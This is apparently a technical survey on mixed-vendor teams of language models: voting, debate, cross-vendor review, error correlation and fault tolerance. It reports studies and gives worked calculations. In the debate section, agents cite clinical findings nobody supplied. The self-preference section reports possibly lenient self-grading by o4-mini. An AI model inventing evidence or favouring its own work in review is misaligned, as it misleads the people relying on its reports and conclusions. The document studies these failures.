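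Mixing vendors slightly increased the variety on all three tasks. The detailed results show that mixed teams have a higher limit on team size, but adding agents near that limit still contributes almost nothing. The abstract overstates this result by describing mixed teams as escaping the limit.

Variety is an imperfect measure of a team's value. A team also scores 1 when all its agents give the right answer, and two of the tasks had four answer options, so no team could score above 4 on them. Records of whether each agent was right or wrong are stronger evidence. Before any discussion, the 30 Qwen agents had an error correlation of 0.96 on MMLU-Hard, which makes them equivalent to about 1.04 independent voters. Bertalanič and Fortuna give no such figure for the mixed teams.

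The same-model teams also show that unanimity is weak evidence that an answer is right. After discussion, all 30 Qwen agents agreed on 76% of the GPQA questions, but they were unanimously wrong on 48% of all the questions, so most of their unanimous answers were mistakes.

Small pilots were a good guide to larger teams when all the agents used the same model. In that case, predictions from pilots of up to five agents were off by 5% to 12% on average. The average error for mixed teams was 27%, so an operator who wants a large mixed team should test it at full size.

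### Questions that every model gets wrong

Correlations between pairs of models don't fully determine how accurate a vote will be. In this invented example, two teams of three models answer 100 questions. In both teams, each model is wrong on 20 questions and each pair is wrong together on eight, so the error correlation is 0.25 and each team is equivalent to two independent voters.

| Questions | Team 1 | Team 2 |
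|---|---|---|
| All three models right | 56 | 64 |
| One model wrong | 36 | 12 |
| Two models wrong | 0 | 24 |
| All three models wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Majority right | 92 | 76 |

Team 1's models make their shared mistakes on the same eight questions, where voting cannot correct them. In Team 2, at least one model is right on every question, but on 24 questions the other two outvote it. As a result, Team 2's vote is less accurate than any of its members alone.

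Chen studies the fourth row, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. Neither voting nor any other method that picks one of the models' answers can get these questions right. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of the 330 problems used, or 5.2%. A calculation based only on the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%.

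Turkmen and colleagues found that the same kind of calculation fitted their 12 models well. Pool size probably explains why Chen's result differed, since in Chen's data the prediction was exact for a pool of two models and the underestimate grew as the pool did. The 10% floor for voters from different vendors may therefore be too optimistic for large teams, but the calculation should be more accurate for a vote among three or five models.

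A multiple-choice benchmark can make a team look more complementary than it will be on open-ended work. For each of 79 multiple-choice GPQA questions, at least one model in a large pool was right. When Chen asked the same questions without the answer options, there were ten that no model got right. With dozens of models and only four options to choose from, at least one model is likely to be right by luck.

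### Fifteen models on Colombian law

A vote may miss the right answer even when one of the models gives it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from 12 providers. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%.

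Manrique and colleagues attribute the result to shared mistakes. Models that failed on the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This greatly reduced the benefit of voting. The models were right about 75% of the time on average, and 15 independent voters with that accuracy would have reached a correct majority on about 98% of the questions.

Shared mistakes don't explain the whole gap between the vote and Gemini, because the vote also gave Gemini no more weight than Cohere's Command R, which scored 57.7%. The vote still did better than 11 of its 15 members, and the four it didn't beat came from four different vendors. A vote among those four would have been a better test of mixing vendors, but the study doesn't report one.

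*BioEVAL* (2026), a benchmark of 359 bioengineering questions, includes votes among the strongest models. The best single model scored 90.0%, and a vote among the top three scored the same. Votes among the top five and the top seven each scored 91.1%, a gain of about four questions over the best single model, with five or seven times as many calls.

The legal study also grouped models by how often they gave the same answer, and the groups followed ability rather than vendor. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is partly because highly accurate models necessarily agree often. Two models that are each right on 90% of questions must agree on at least 80%. The grouping is therefore weaker evidence of shared mistakes than the agreement among models that failed.

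Some of the shared mistakes came from flaws in the test. Every model failed the same five questions, one of which depended on a document the models didn't have, while another was ambiguous. A question that only one model got right had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

### Diversity scores and ability

The legal study tested only one team. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested every possible three-model vote on three benchmarks. A vote counted as right if at least two of the three models were right. The last two columns show how often a vote beat its best member.

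| Benchmark | Models | Teams | Best member chosen on the same questions | Best member chosen on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 30 | 4,060 | 10.0% | 16.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 22 | 1,540 | 4.7% | 12.8% |
| MuSiQue (linking facts across documents) | 20 | 1,140 | 0.6% | 3.4% |

The last column is closer to an operator's position, because an operator has to pick the best model from past results. Most votes still failed to beat that model. In every team, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best model missed. But the other two members outvoted the best model's correct answers about three to four times as often as they corrected its wrong ones.

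These teams include many that no operator would choose. Model accuracy on MMLU-Pro ranged from about 40% to 92%, and two weak models can easily outvote a strong one. The percentages therefore apply to voting among arbitrary rather than well-matched models.

Kim then tested whether common diversity scores can identify the good teams. One score, the share of questions that two models don't both get right, was almost equivalent to low accuracy, with a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99. Two identical models that are each right 60% of the time score 0.4, although combining them gains nothing, while two models that are each right 90% of the time can't score above 0.2, however different their mistakes are. An operator who picks the team with the highest score will mostly pick weak models.

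The share of questions that both members of a pair get wrong is more useful. For three models, the gain from voting is exactly

1 − *B* − 3*D* + 2*F*

where *B* is the best member's accuracy, *D* the average share of questions that a pair gets wrong together, and *F* the share that all three get wrong. For the two invented teams above, the formula gives a gain of 12 points and a loss of 4. A lower *D* helps when the other two terms stay the same, so some link between shared failures and the gain is guaranteed by arithmetic.

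After Kim controlled for the accuracy of all three members, the correlation between *D* and the gain was −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, −0.20 on TruthfulQA and −0.07 on MuSiQue. On new questions, none of the five diversity scores in the study added much to a prediction based on the members' accuracies. An operator should therefore measure accuracy first and use shared failures to choose between teams of similar ability.

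### Selecting voters that fail differently

Mixing models improves voting, like other ways of combining answers, more when the models are equally capable. Chen took six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% and compared teams of different models with repeated answers from the best one. With three answers each, the mixed teams scored 2.7 points higher on average and led in all 60 splits of the data. Their error correlation was 0.42, compared with 0.80 for the repeated answers, so their three answers were worth about 1.6 independent voters instead of 1.2. On MATH-500, the mixed teams led by 2.0 points, which was not statistically significant.

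Turkmen and colleagues developed a method for choosing which models to combine. It starts with the most accurate model, then repeatedly adds the one whose answers provide the most new information about the correct answer. They tested it with 12 models on 8,366 medical questions that asked whether a proposed answer was right. The four most accurate models were all from OpenAI, but in a typical run the method chose two from OpenAI and one each from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google.

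The teams of five that the method chose were wrong on 16.3% of questions, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. This improvement is about as small as the one from selecting teams by score, described under role assignment. The method also needs many questions with known answers, because it learns what each pattern of yes and no answers implies instead of taking a simple majority. Five voters can produce 32 patterns and 12 voters can produce 4,096, many of which rarely occur in the data, so the largest teams did worse.

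Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimate diversity without any questions from the task. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how similarly the models write:

1. They compress two models' responses to the same prompt, first separately and then joined together. If the joined text takes up little more space than one response, the two have a lot of structure in common.
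2. They shuffle the bytes in each response and repeat the measurement. Shuffling keeps the length and the characters but destroys their order.
3. They remove the part of the first result that the second predicts. The remainder reflects how the responses are put together, and not just their length or the characters they use.

Pairs of models that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks in the study, after controls for ability and differences in meaning. The average correlation was modest, at −0.22. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared mistakes once this measure was held fixed, so two models can give answers that differ in meaning and still tend to fail together.

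Tieman and Markou then scored all 501,942 possible teams of five and took the 200 most diverse for each benchmark. With a majority vote, these teams gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other teams of similar ability. They also gave more correct answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6, and on the remaining questions no answer had a majority. The researchers compared teams only with other teams, so the result doesn't show that these votes beat the best single model. The diversity score could still help an operator shorten a list of equally good candidates before paying for a full test.

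An easier way to get variety is to ask one model the same question in different words. Rosales and Miret (2025), in *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?*, compared this with voting across models, using older GPT and Llama models on yes-or-no questions. Voting across three models from one family mostly scored between the best and worst of the three, while voting across three rewordings came closer to the best single rewording or beat it.

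However, the rewordings themselves often lowered scores. GPT-4 scored 80.4% on one set of questions when asked directly and 77.9% with a vote across rewordings. But on a set of medical questions, the vote raised its score from 68.5% to 81.8%. Rosales and Miret never mixed vendors in one vote, so their result isn't evidence against doing so, but it gives the operator another inexpensive baseline to try.

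### Estimating error correlation on one's own tasks

An operator can measure shared mistakes by running each candidate once on the same tasks and saving its answers. The operator can then calculate the result of any vote from these answers without calling the models again.

1. Collect several hundred real tasks with confirmed answers, in the format the system will use. Set half of them aside.
2. Run every candidate separately on the first half, and run the best one several times. Save the answers themselves, because the scores alone don't show whether wrong answers match.
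3. Read the tasks that every model got wrong. Correct or remove those with missing information or a faulty answer key.
4. Drop any model that is clearly weaker than the best, unless it is right on many tasks that the best one misses.
5. For each remaining pair, calculate the error correlation and the share of jointly missed tasks on which the two gave the same wrong answer.
6. Calculate the votes for the most promising teams and choose one.
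7. Run that team on the second half, and compare it with the best single model and with a vote among repeated answers from that model.

For the fifth step, count the tasks that both models get right (*a*), only the first (*b*), only the second (*c*) and neither (*d*). The error correlation is

ρ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

Suppose an operator uses model A and is considering model B from another vendor. On 400 tasks, both are right on 296, only A is right on 40, only B is right on 24, and both are wrong on 40. A is right on 84% and B on 80%. The correlation between their errors is 0.46, close to Chen's figure for different vendors on the mix of benchmarks. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 13 tasks.

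B is right on 24 of the tasks that A misses, so even a perfect way of choosing between the two would gain only 6 points over A alone. Chen proposes a version of this check that allows for the limited sample by using the lowest plausible share of joint failures. Here that share is about 7.6% instead of 10%, which raises the limit to about 8 points if A's accuracy is taken as exact. If a gain of that size wouldn't cover the cost of a second vendor, the operator can stop here.

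A real vote will gain less than the limit. It needs at least three voters, because a majority of two requires both to be right, so the pair can't beat its better member. Suppose the operator adds model C from a third vendor and tests the vote on the 400 tasks in the second half. The vote corrects 14 of A's mistakes and overrules A on 9 tasks where A was right. The net gain is 5 tasks, or 1.25 percentage points, with a 95% range from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 3.6. Confirming a gain this small would take about 2,000 tasks.

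Whether that gain is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. An improvement of 1.25 points is one more correct answer in every 80 tasks. The vote needs two extra calls per task, so each additional correct answer requires 160 extra calls. That may be worthwhile for a medical or legal question, but probably not for sorting email. The operator should make the same calculation for repeated answers from A.

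## Debate and review between different vendors' models

In a debate or a review, unlike in a vote, agents read each other's work and can change their answers, so they may correct a mistake or give up a right answer.

### How a debate works

A typical debate has four steps:

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. Each agent reads the others' answers and reasoning, then keeps or revises its own answer.
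3. The agents repeat the second step for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The software takes a majority vote over the final answers, or a separate model chooses one.

In *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, three "doctor" agents speak in turn and end each message with a ranked list of diagnoses. A fourth agent, the supervisor, gives feedback and writes the final list after at most 13 turns. In the mixed-vendor team, the doctors run on OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

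One patient had a small lower jaw, a cleft palate and an abnormally shaped chest. o4-mini answered first and missed the correct diagnosis, a rare syndrome of the jaw and ribs. Gemini added it in third place, and Claude kept it there. The supervisor then suggested ranking the diseases by how central the chest abnormality was to each, and o4-mini moved the syndrome to first place. A team of three o4-mini doctor agents never listed the syndrome.

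In the transcript of this case, the agents reached the right diagnosis, but some of their confidence was based on evidence that nobody had given them. The opening description mentioned only an abnormal chest, but Gemini later cited "multiple posterior rib gaps" as a finding, and Claude called this detail game-changing.

A second case had the opposite result. o4-mini correctly ranked a kidney disease first. Gemini moved it to sixth, and Claude left it out in favor of hormonal and metabolic disorders. In the next round, o4-mini dropped it too. Three o4-mini doctor agents working together ranked it first throughout.

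### The clinical diagnosis study in full

The study compared each model alone, three doctor agents running on the same model, and the mixed team. It used three sets of rare-disease cases (40 in MME, 88 in HMS and 370 in LIRICAL) and 165 difficult case reports from the DiagnosisArena benchmark. The first number in each cell is the percentage of cases where the right disease came first, and the second is the percentage where it appeared anywhere on the list. The list had five places for DiagnosisArena and ten for the others.

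| | MME | HMS | LIRICAL | DiagnosisArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini alone | 10.0 / 27.5 | 43.2 / 76.1 | 28.6 / 48.5 | 32.1 / 46.1 |
| Gemini alone | 30.0 / 47.5 | 47.7 / 70.5 | 36.2 / 54.0 | 20.0 / 31.5 |
| Claude alone | 2.5 / 42.5 | 39.8 / 75.0 | 29.4 / 52.3 | 19.4 / 29.7 |
| Three o4-mini doctors | 15.0 / 35.0 | 47.7 / 77.3 | 30.3 / 47.4 | 35.8 / 47.9 |
| Three Gemini doctors | 35.0 / 47.5 | 43.2 / 59.1 | 33.8 / 51.0 | 33.9 / 44.2 |
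| Three Claude doctors | 35.0 / 57.5 | 43.2 / 72.7 | 31.9 / 52.6 | 32.7 / 45.5 |
| One doctor from each vendor | 40.0 / 65.0 | 51.1 / 77.3 | 35.7 / 57.2 | 36.4 / 49.1 |

The mixed team was best or tied for best in every column except one, where Gemini alone ranked the right disease first slightly more often on LIRICAL. Across the roughly 500 cases in the three rare-disease sets, the mixed team ranked the right disease first in only about five more cases than Gemini alone, but included it somewhere on its list in about 25 more. On DiagnosisArena, the mixed team beat three o4-mini doctors by one case.

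The researchers also report that in 22.5% of MME cases, the mixed team recovered a diagnosis that the best single model had missed, and that it lost none of that model's correct diagnoses. This doesn't match the scores, since the mixed team's 65.0% is only 17.5 points above Gemini's 47.5%. The 22.5% figure fits a comparison with Claude instead. On the other datasets, the mixed team lost a correct diagnosis in roughly 7% to 14% of cases, but it generally recovered more than it lost.

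All the teams in the table had o4-mini as supervisor, so the Gemini and Claude teams already combined two vendors. This may explain why both teams did so much better on DiagnosisArena than Gemini or Claude did alone. Their scores were close to the 32.1% that o4-mini scored by itself. The mixed team still ranked the right disease first more often than any other team even when the researchers repeated the MME test with Gemini or Claude as supervisor.

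The study is good evidence that this mixed team was useful for listing possible diagnoses. It doesn't show that the conversation between the models made the team useful, because it didn't compare the team with a vote among the three models' separate answers or with repeated attempts by one model.

### Two conflicting studies of mixed debate

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five debate designs with four models on nine benchmarks, using the same model for every agent in a debate. Each design beat a single agent told to think step by step in at most 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. To improve on these results, they proposed mixing different models in a debate.

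They then mixed two models, choosing GPT-4o-mini or Meta's Llama-3.1-70B at random for each message an agent wrote. The table gives average accuracy over the nine benchmarks for the four designs tested this way.

| Debate design | All GPT-4o-mini | All Llama | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Minds | 74.3 | 69.9 | 76.7 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4 | 66.5 | 75.7 |
| ChatEval | 74.8 | 69.6 | 75.1 |
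| AgentVerse | 75.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the mixed team gained 2.7% to 8.2% over the average of the two same-model teams. The mixed team beat the better of those two teams in three debate designs and fell behind it in the fourth. On individual benchmarks, it beat the better same-model team in only 13 of 36 comparisons. GPT-4o-mini working alone, step by step, averaged 77.0%, more than any of the mixed debates, although the debates used about six model calls per question.

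In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a less favorable conclusion about mixing models. They tested three designs. In LLM Debate, three agents revise their answers after reading each other's. DMAD also gives each agent a different method of reasoning, while Div-MAD has one agent argue for an answer and another against it. The mixed teams used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table compares the mixed teams with the worst and best same-model teams, with each row averaged over three benchmarks.

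| Design and type of question | Worst same-model | Mixed | Best same-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Debate, text | 63.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Div-MAD, text | 45.9 | 62.4 | 66.2 |
| DMAD, text | 54.1 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| LLM Debate, text and images | 29.3 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| Div-MAD, text and images | 27.3 | 49.6 | 46.0 |
| DMAD, text and images | 26.3 | 58.3 | 63.2 |

Mixed teams beat the best same-model team once and tied with it once. The win is doubtful because the study's main results imply that an all-Qwen team averaged 49.5% in that condition, not 46.0%.

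The two studies mostly agree when their results are compared against the same baseline. In M3MAD-Bench, every mixed team also scored above the midpoint between the worst and best same-model teams. Mixing models beat an average choice of model but did not reliably beat the best one.

Some of the remaining difference may come from the choice of models. In the Society of Minds design, GPT-4o-mini scored 75.4% on competition mathematics against Llama's 57.3%, while Llama scored 84.6% on general knowledge against GPT-4o-mini's 74.7%. Two models with such different strengths can do well together on a broad set of questions, even if one or the other would be the better choice for any given subject.

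Li and colleagues also examined 100 failed debates. In 65, the agents had reinforced each other's mistakes. In another 17, an agent had given the right answer but the final step had failed to select it. Because the sample included only failures, it can't show how often debate helps.

### Debate against a vote with the same budget

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate with majority voting for 80 teams of three different small models, using questions on arithmetic, school mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. Each team produced nine answers over three rounds of debate. The baseline was a majority vote over nine answers that the same models gave separately, three from each.

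The debates averaged 88.4% and the votes 89.4%, a small but statistically significant difference. A second set of problems gave nearly the same result. Debate won only 83 of the 320 comparisons between a team's debate and its own vote on one task.

On knowledge questions, some mixed teams of weak or middling models beat their best member's solo score by at least 10 points. In these teams, debate gained 13.5 points on average, while the vote gained 16.4. This supports the claim that different models can make up for each other's weaknesses, but they don't need to debate to do so. Votes weighted by each member's solo accuracy did better still.

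Debate did help, but nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange. In a test of ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% before any exchange to 87.2% after one, then stayed flat through the fifth round. Agents changed wrong answers to right ones about twice as often as the reverse. Mixed teams also overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for same-model teams. Using different models may therefore make debate better at correcting errors, but voting with the same number of answers worked slightly better than debate.

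The two methods produced the same number of answers, but in the same-model comparison debate used 3.4 times as many tokens and took 1.6 times as long, because the agents had to read each other's messages. Some debates also exceeded the model's length limit. In seven-agent debates with Qwen3.5-27B, at least 93% of final answers were empty on three of the tasks. When Ferreira and colleagues raised the limit, a 1.8-point deficit for same-model debate nearly disappeared. In a mixed-vendor debate, the model with the smallest limit could fail first, so the operator should count empty answers separately from wrong ones.

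These results are for short questions and models that run on modest hardware. They may not apply to tasks like the split maze, where agents hold different information, because collecting more separate answers doesn't combine facts that the agents haven't shared.

### Teams that know who the expert is

Discussion could still be worthwhile if a team learned to follow its best member. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, using exercises psychologists have long used on human groups. In one, a team ranks 15 items by their importance for survival on the Moon. The researchers gave one of four agents NASA's reasoning about the items. After four rounds of discussion, the agents voted on a ranking.

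Some teams used only Claude 3.5 Haiku or only GPT-4o-mini, and others had two agents of each. The table shows the average error across all these teams. A team's error is the total number of places by which the items in its ranking are off from their correct positions, so lower is better.

| Task | One expert alone | Team of four experts | One expert, team told who | One expert, team not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
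| Survival on the Moon | 15.0 | 16.2 | 25.4 | 25.1 |
| Survival at sea | 21.4 | 19.1 | 30.6 | 31.8 |
| Choosing a student president | 2.6 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 6.1 |

Telling the team who the expert was made almost no difference on the two survival tasks, even though agents were instructed to start from the expert's full ranking and avoid averaging. A team of four experts did about as well as one expert, so the problem came from the three agents who knew less rather than from discussion itself.

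The transcripts show how the teams diluted the expert's answer. In one, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list because the spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another agent acknowledged the point, then proposed eighth place as a compromise. On two of the three tasks, teams that compromised more had larger errors, and teams that deferred more had smaller ones. Larger teams also did worse relative to the expert. The pattern appeared in both same-model and mixed-vendor teams.

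Pappu and colleagues then tested stronger models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Every team included models from both vendors. In this experiment, the researchers named the "expert" separately for each question, choosing the member that had done best on it.

| Benchmark | Best member alone | Vote without discussion | Discussion, expert not named | Discussion, expert named | At least one member right |
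|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 52.0 | 44.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0 | 14.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

The study's best-known figure, a loss of up to 41.1%, comes from Humanity's Last Exam. It is the relative gap between the team's score of 28.0% and the 47.5% of questions that at least one member got right. On the same test, the team scored only one point below its best member. The clearest shortfall against a best member was on MATH-500, where three weaker models pulled the team's score more than ten points below GPT-4o-mini's.

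Teams that knew which member was the expert on each question beat their best member on four of the five benchmarks. However, the researchers identified the experts from the scored answers, which an operator won't have for a new question. An operator would need another way to tell which model to trust, such as each model's record on similar questions.

Discussion also beat a simple vote on all five benchmarks, which seems to contradict the results for small models. But the comparison was unequal because the vote used one answer from each agent, while the discussion ran for four more rounds. The agents' abilities also varied widely. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 scored 29.0% and the other three scored between 12.5% and 15.0%, so a vote could easily reject a correct answer that GPT-5 might defend in discussion. Even on that benchmark, using GPT-5 alone would have been cheaper than the discussion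 and about as accurate.

### How a review works

In a review, the agents don't all answer the question. One produces the work and another looks for faults:

1. The author writes a plan, program or report.
2. The reviewer receives the task and the draft, then lists specific problems.
3. The author checks each problem and decides whether to change anything.
4. The system tests the revised work, or sends it back for another review.

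GitHub gives several examples of errors its code reviewer caught. In one program, a loop overwrote the same entry on each pass, so three of four search categories disappeared without an error message. In another, new code stopped writing a value that three other files still needed. Both faults are easy to confirm once someone points them out, which makes the third step reliable.

A reviewer can also make correct work worse. Suppose a coder correctly blocks the warehouse cell at row 2, column 5, but the reviewer reads (2, 5) as column 2, row 5 and reports that the program blocks the wrong cell. If the coder accepts the comment without checking it, the resulting change introduces a bug. The coder should therefore run a test or find the relevant line in the task before changing the code, especially when the reviewer sounds certain.

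### Whether models favor their own vendor's work

A model may overlook mistakes that resemble its own, or prefer writing in its own style. Researchers call this self-preference. It is one of the main arguments for using a reviewer from another vendor, but there is little direct evidence from controlled tests of review.

In the clinical study, the researchers tried every combination of three supervisors and three sets of doctors on the 40 MME cases, which provides a useful indirect test. The table shows how often the correct disease came first in the final list.

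| Supervisor | o4-mini doctors | Gemini doctors | Claude doctors | Mixed doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 15.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| Gemini | 32.5 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 40.0 |
| Claude | 22.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 42.5 |

Among teams whose doctors all used the same model, the average was 25.0% with a supervisor on that model and 30.8% with one from another vendor. Each model fills each role equally often in both averages, so differences in overall ability can't explain the gap. This is some evidence for cross-vendor review, but most of the gap comes from the teams with o4-mini doctors, and a single case is worth 2.5 points of a team's score. The supervisor also leads the discussion and writes the final list, so the gap may not be due to review alone.

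In the same study, o4-mini judged whether each list contained the right disease, including lists it had written itself, so it could have favored its own. The researchers repeated the scoring with BioLORD, which matches disease names by meaning and comes from none of the three vendors. BioLORD gave lower scores overall, but the three models kept the same order on the rare-disease cases. Their first-place scores also fell by similar proportions, which suggests that o4-mini showed little favoritism.

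MME was an exception. When o4-mini graded its own lists, it found the right disease in 27.5% of cases, but BioLORD found it in only 7.5%. Gemini's score fell much less, from 47.5% to 40.0%. o4-mini may have graded its own answers leniently, or BioLORD may have missed correct names that o4-mini worded differently. The larger LIRICAL set shows no such difference between the models. Comparing a diagnosis with an answer key also leaves less room for bias than judging the quality of an essay.

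The choice of judge can matter even if no model favors its own family. Ferreira and colleagues had models from Google and OpenAI check the facts in short biographies. The judges' vendor affected the scores more than their size did. One finding, that giving agents invented personalities made the biographies less accurate, was statistically significant only with Google's Gemma as judge.

An operator can measure self-preference directly by collecting wrong answers from models A and B and having each model review all of them. Let *A*₍ᴮ₎ be the share of B's wrong answers that A accepts, and define the other three shares the same way. The extra leniency towards a model's own work is

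½[(*A*₍ᴬ₎ − *A*₍ᴮ₎) + (*B*₍ᴮ₎ − *B*₍ᴬ₎)]

If model A accepts 30% of its own errors and 20% of B's, while model B accepts 25% of its own and 22% of A's, the models accept their own errors more often than each other's by an average of ½(10 + 3) = 6.5 percentage points. Averaging the two differences prevents a generally lenient reviewer, or a model whose errors are hard to spot, from distorting the result. The test should also include correct answers, because a reviewer that rejects everything would accept no errors but would be useless.

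### Products that use a second vendor

GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, includes a reviewer called Rubber Duck. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* explains that the reviewer runs on a different model from the main agent and can check plans, designs, code and tests. The main agent can request a review when it has drafted a plan, made a complicated change, written tests but not yet run them, or got stuck.

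GitHub tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as reviewer on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks from real projects. The pair closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, though the practical value of this depends on the size of that gap. On harder tasks that involved at least three files and would normally take more than 70 steps, the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone.

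This result supports adding a strong reviewer but doesn't isolate the effect of using a second vendor, because GitHub reports no comparison with Sonnet reviewing its own work or Opus reviewing Sonnet's. In May, GitHub (2026) added Claude as a reviewer for GPT models' work and switched the reviewer for Claude sessions to GPT-5.5, but it gave no new scores with the announcement.

In Microsoft's Researcher agent, GPT drafts a research report and Claude checks its structure, completeness and sources, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* reports that Researcher with this review step scored 7.0 points (13.88%) higher than the best system in the original study of DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks. These figures imply scores of about 57 and 50. The two products also use different search tools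 and instructions, so the comparison can't show how much the reviewer contributed.

### When to vote, discuss or defer

If one model clearly does better than the others when each is tested alone on the system's own tasks, that model should write the final answer. Other agents can supply facts or point out faults, but giving every agent an equal say may average the best model's answer with worse ones. If different models are best at different kinds of task, the operator can send each task to the model with the best record on that kind.

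When models of similar ability give short answers, the system should start with a vote. Each agent must answer before it reads the other agents' answers, and the harness should save these initial answers. The vote can give more weight to models with better track records. If the result is close and a mistake would be serious, the operator can collect more independent answers or run one round of discussion, whichever did better in testing.

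Discussion is most useful when agents know different things, such as when each has half of a map, or when they can settle a disagreement with a calculation, a document or a test. One exchange is a sensible default for questions with short answers. An agent that changes its answer should name the new fact or the error that persuaded it. Agreement among the other agents is not a good enough reason, as the lost kidney diagnosis shows. If the discussion overturns the original majority answer without such a fact or error, the system should keep that answer or ask a person to decide.

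Programs and long reports rarely match word for word, so agents can't easily vote on them. Review suits them better. A strong reviewer from another vendor is worth trying first, and the operator should compare it with the best reviewer from the writing model's own vendor, counting both the errors each one catches and the correct passages it makes wrong.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, found that debate among copies of one model improved stories, essays and ideas but usually made the results of separate runs more alike. A team that wants many different ideas should therefore collect them all before any agent comments on them, then use discussion to improve the few it chooses.

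## When a member is faulty, hostile, changed or unavailable

Voting, debate and review depend on members being available, competent and cooperative. But an agent can break, an attacker can make it work against the team, its vendor can change the model behind it, or the vendor's service can go down. Outages are usually obvious. In the other three cases, the team may keep producing plausible work, so the operator has to look for the problem.

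### How one fault reaches the rest of the team

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares a team of agents to a network of computers. In both, members work at the same time, see only part of the overall state, exchange messages and sometimes fail. The researchers gave teams of up to five agents 20 programming jobs, some of which depended on others. When agents picked their own jobs, they edited the same file at once, overwrote finished work and started jobs before the parts they needed existed. These teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams whose jobs the researchers assigned in advance.

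Fixed assignments made the teams more vulnerable to slow members, because no other agent could take over a late job. The slowest agent typically took 2.6 seconds longer than the average agent, compared with 1.4 seconds in teams that organized themselves. Computer networks often send a late job to a second machine and keep whichever result arrives first. A mixed-vendor team could send it to another vendor's model, if running the job twice does no harm. Mieczkowski and colleagues used only same-model teams and left ways of tolerating broken members to future work.

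A wrong fact is harder to notice than a slow agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found that the first symptom appeared a median of five steps after the error began. Typically, one agent reached a wrong conclusion and sent it to another, which acted on it. In one of the systems, Magentic-One, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error, but the agents never used it.

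The damage also depends on where the error enters. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, inserted false facts into questions that require information from several documents. They tested six team designs, all running on Alibaba's Qwen models. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points, depending on the model, when the false fact was in the input that all the agents shared, but by only about 2 to 4 points when it was in a single agent's input. Mixing vendors might not help much with errors in shared input, since every model would read the same false fact.

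Messages can also go missing or arrive incomplete. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced these faults in almost 16,000 runs, and about 80% of the runs failed. Among the failures with complete records, 21% gave no immediate sign of trouble. That share rose to 76% when part of a message was missing.

Teams with a flat layout completed 53% of their tasks under these faults, while chains and hierarchies completed about 3%. The flat layout helped mainly when agents late in the process could get the evidence they needed by another route. Switching to a flat layout rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, whereas switching the model rescued at most 4.5%, so giving agents another route to the evidence is more effective than adding another vendor.

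### A broken agent

Most agents cope well when a tool plainly fails, but not when it returns bad data. *AgentCheck* (2026) altered the results of tool calls for five agents built on models from Google, DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI. It tested four kinds of tool failure and four kinds of bad data, with 10 tests of each kind. The agents passed an average of 8.6 to 10 tests for each kind of failure, but only 4.2 to 5.2 for each kind of bad data. The DeepSeek agent passed 29 of the 40 bad-data tests, and the agent built on Meta's Llama passed 13. An operator should therefore test each model with wrong, missing and outdated data as well as with error messages.

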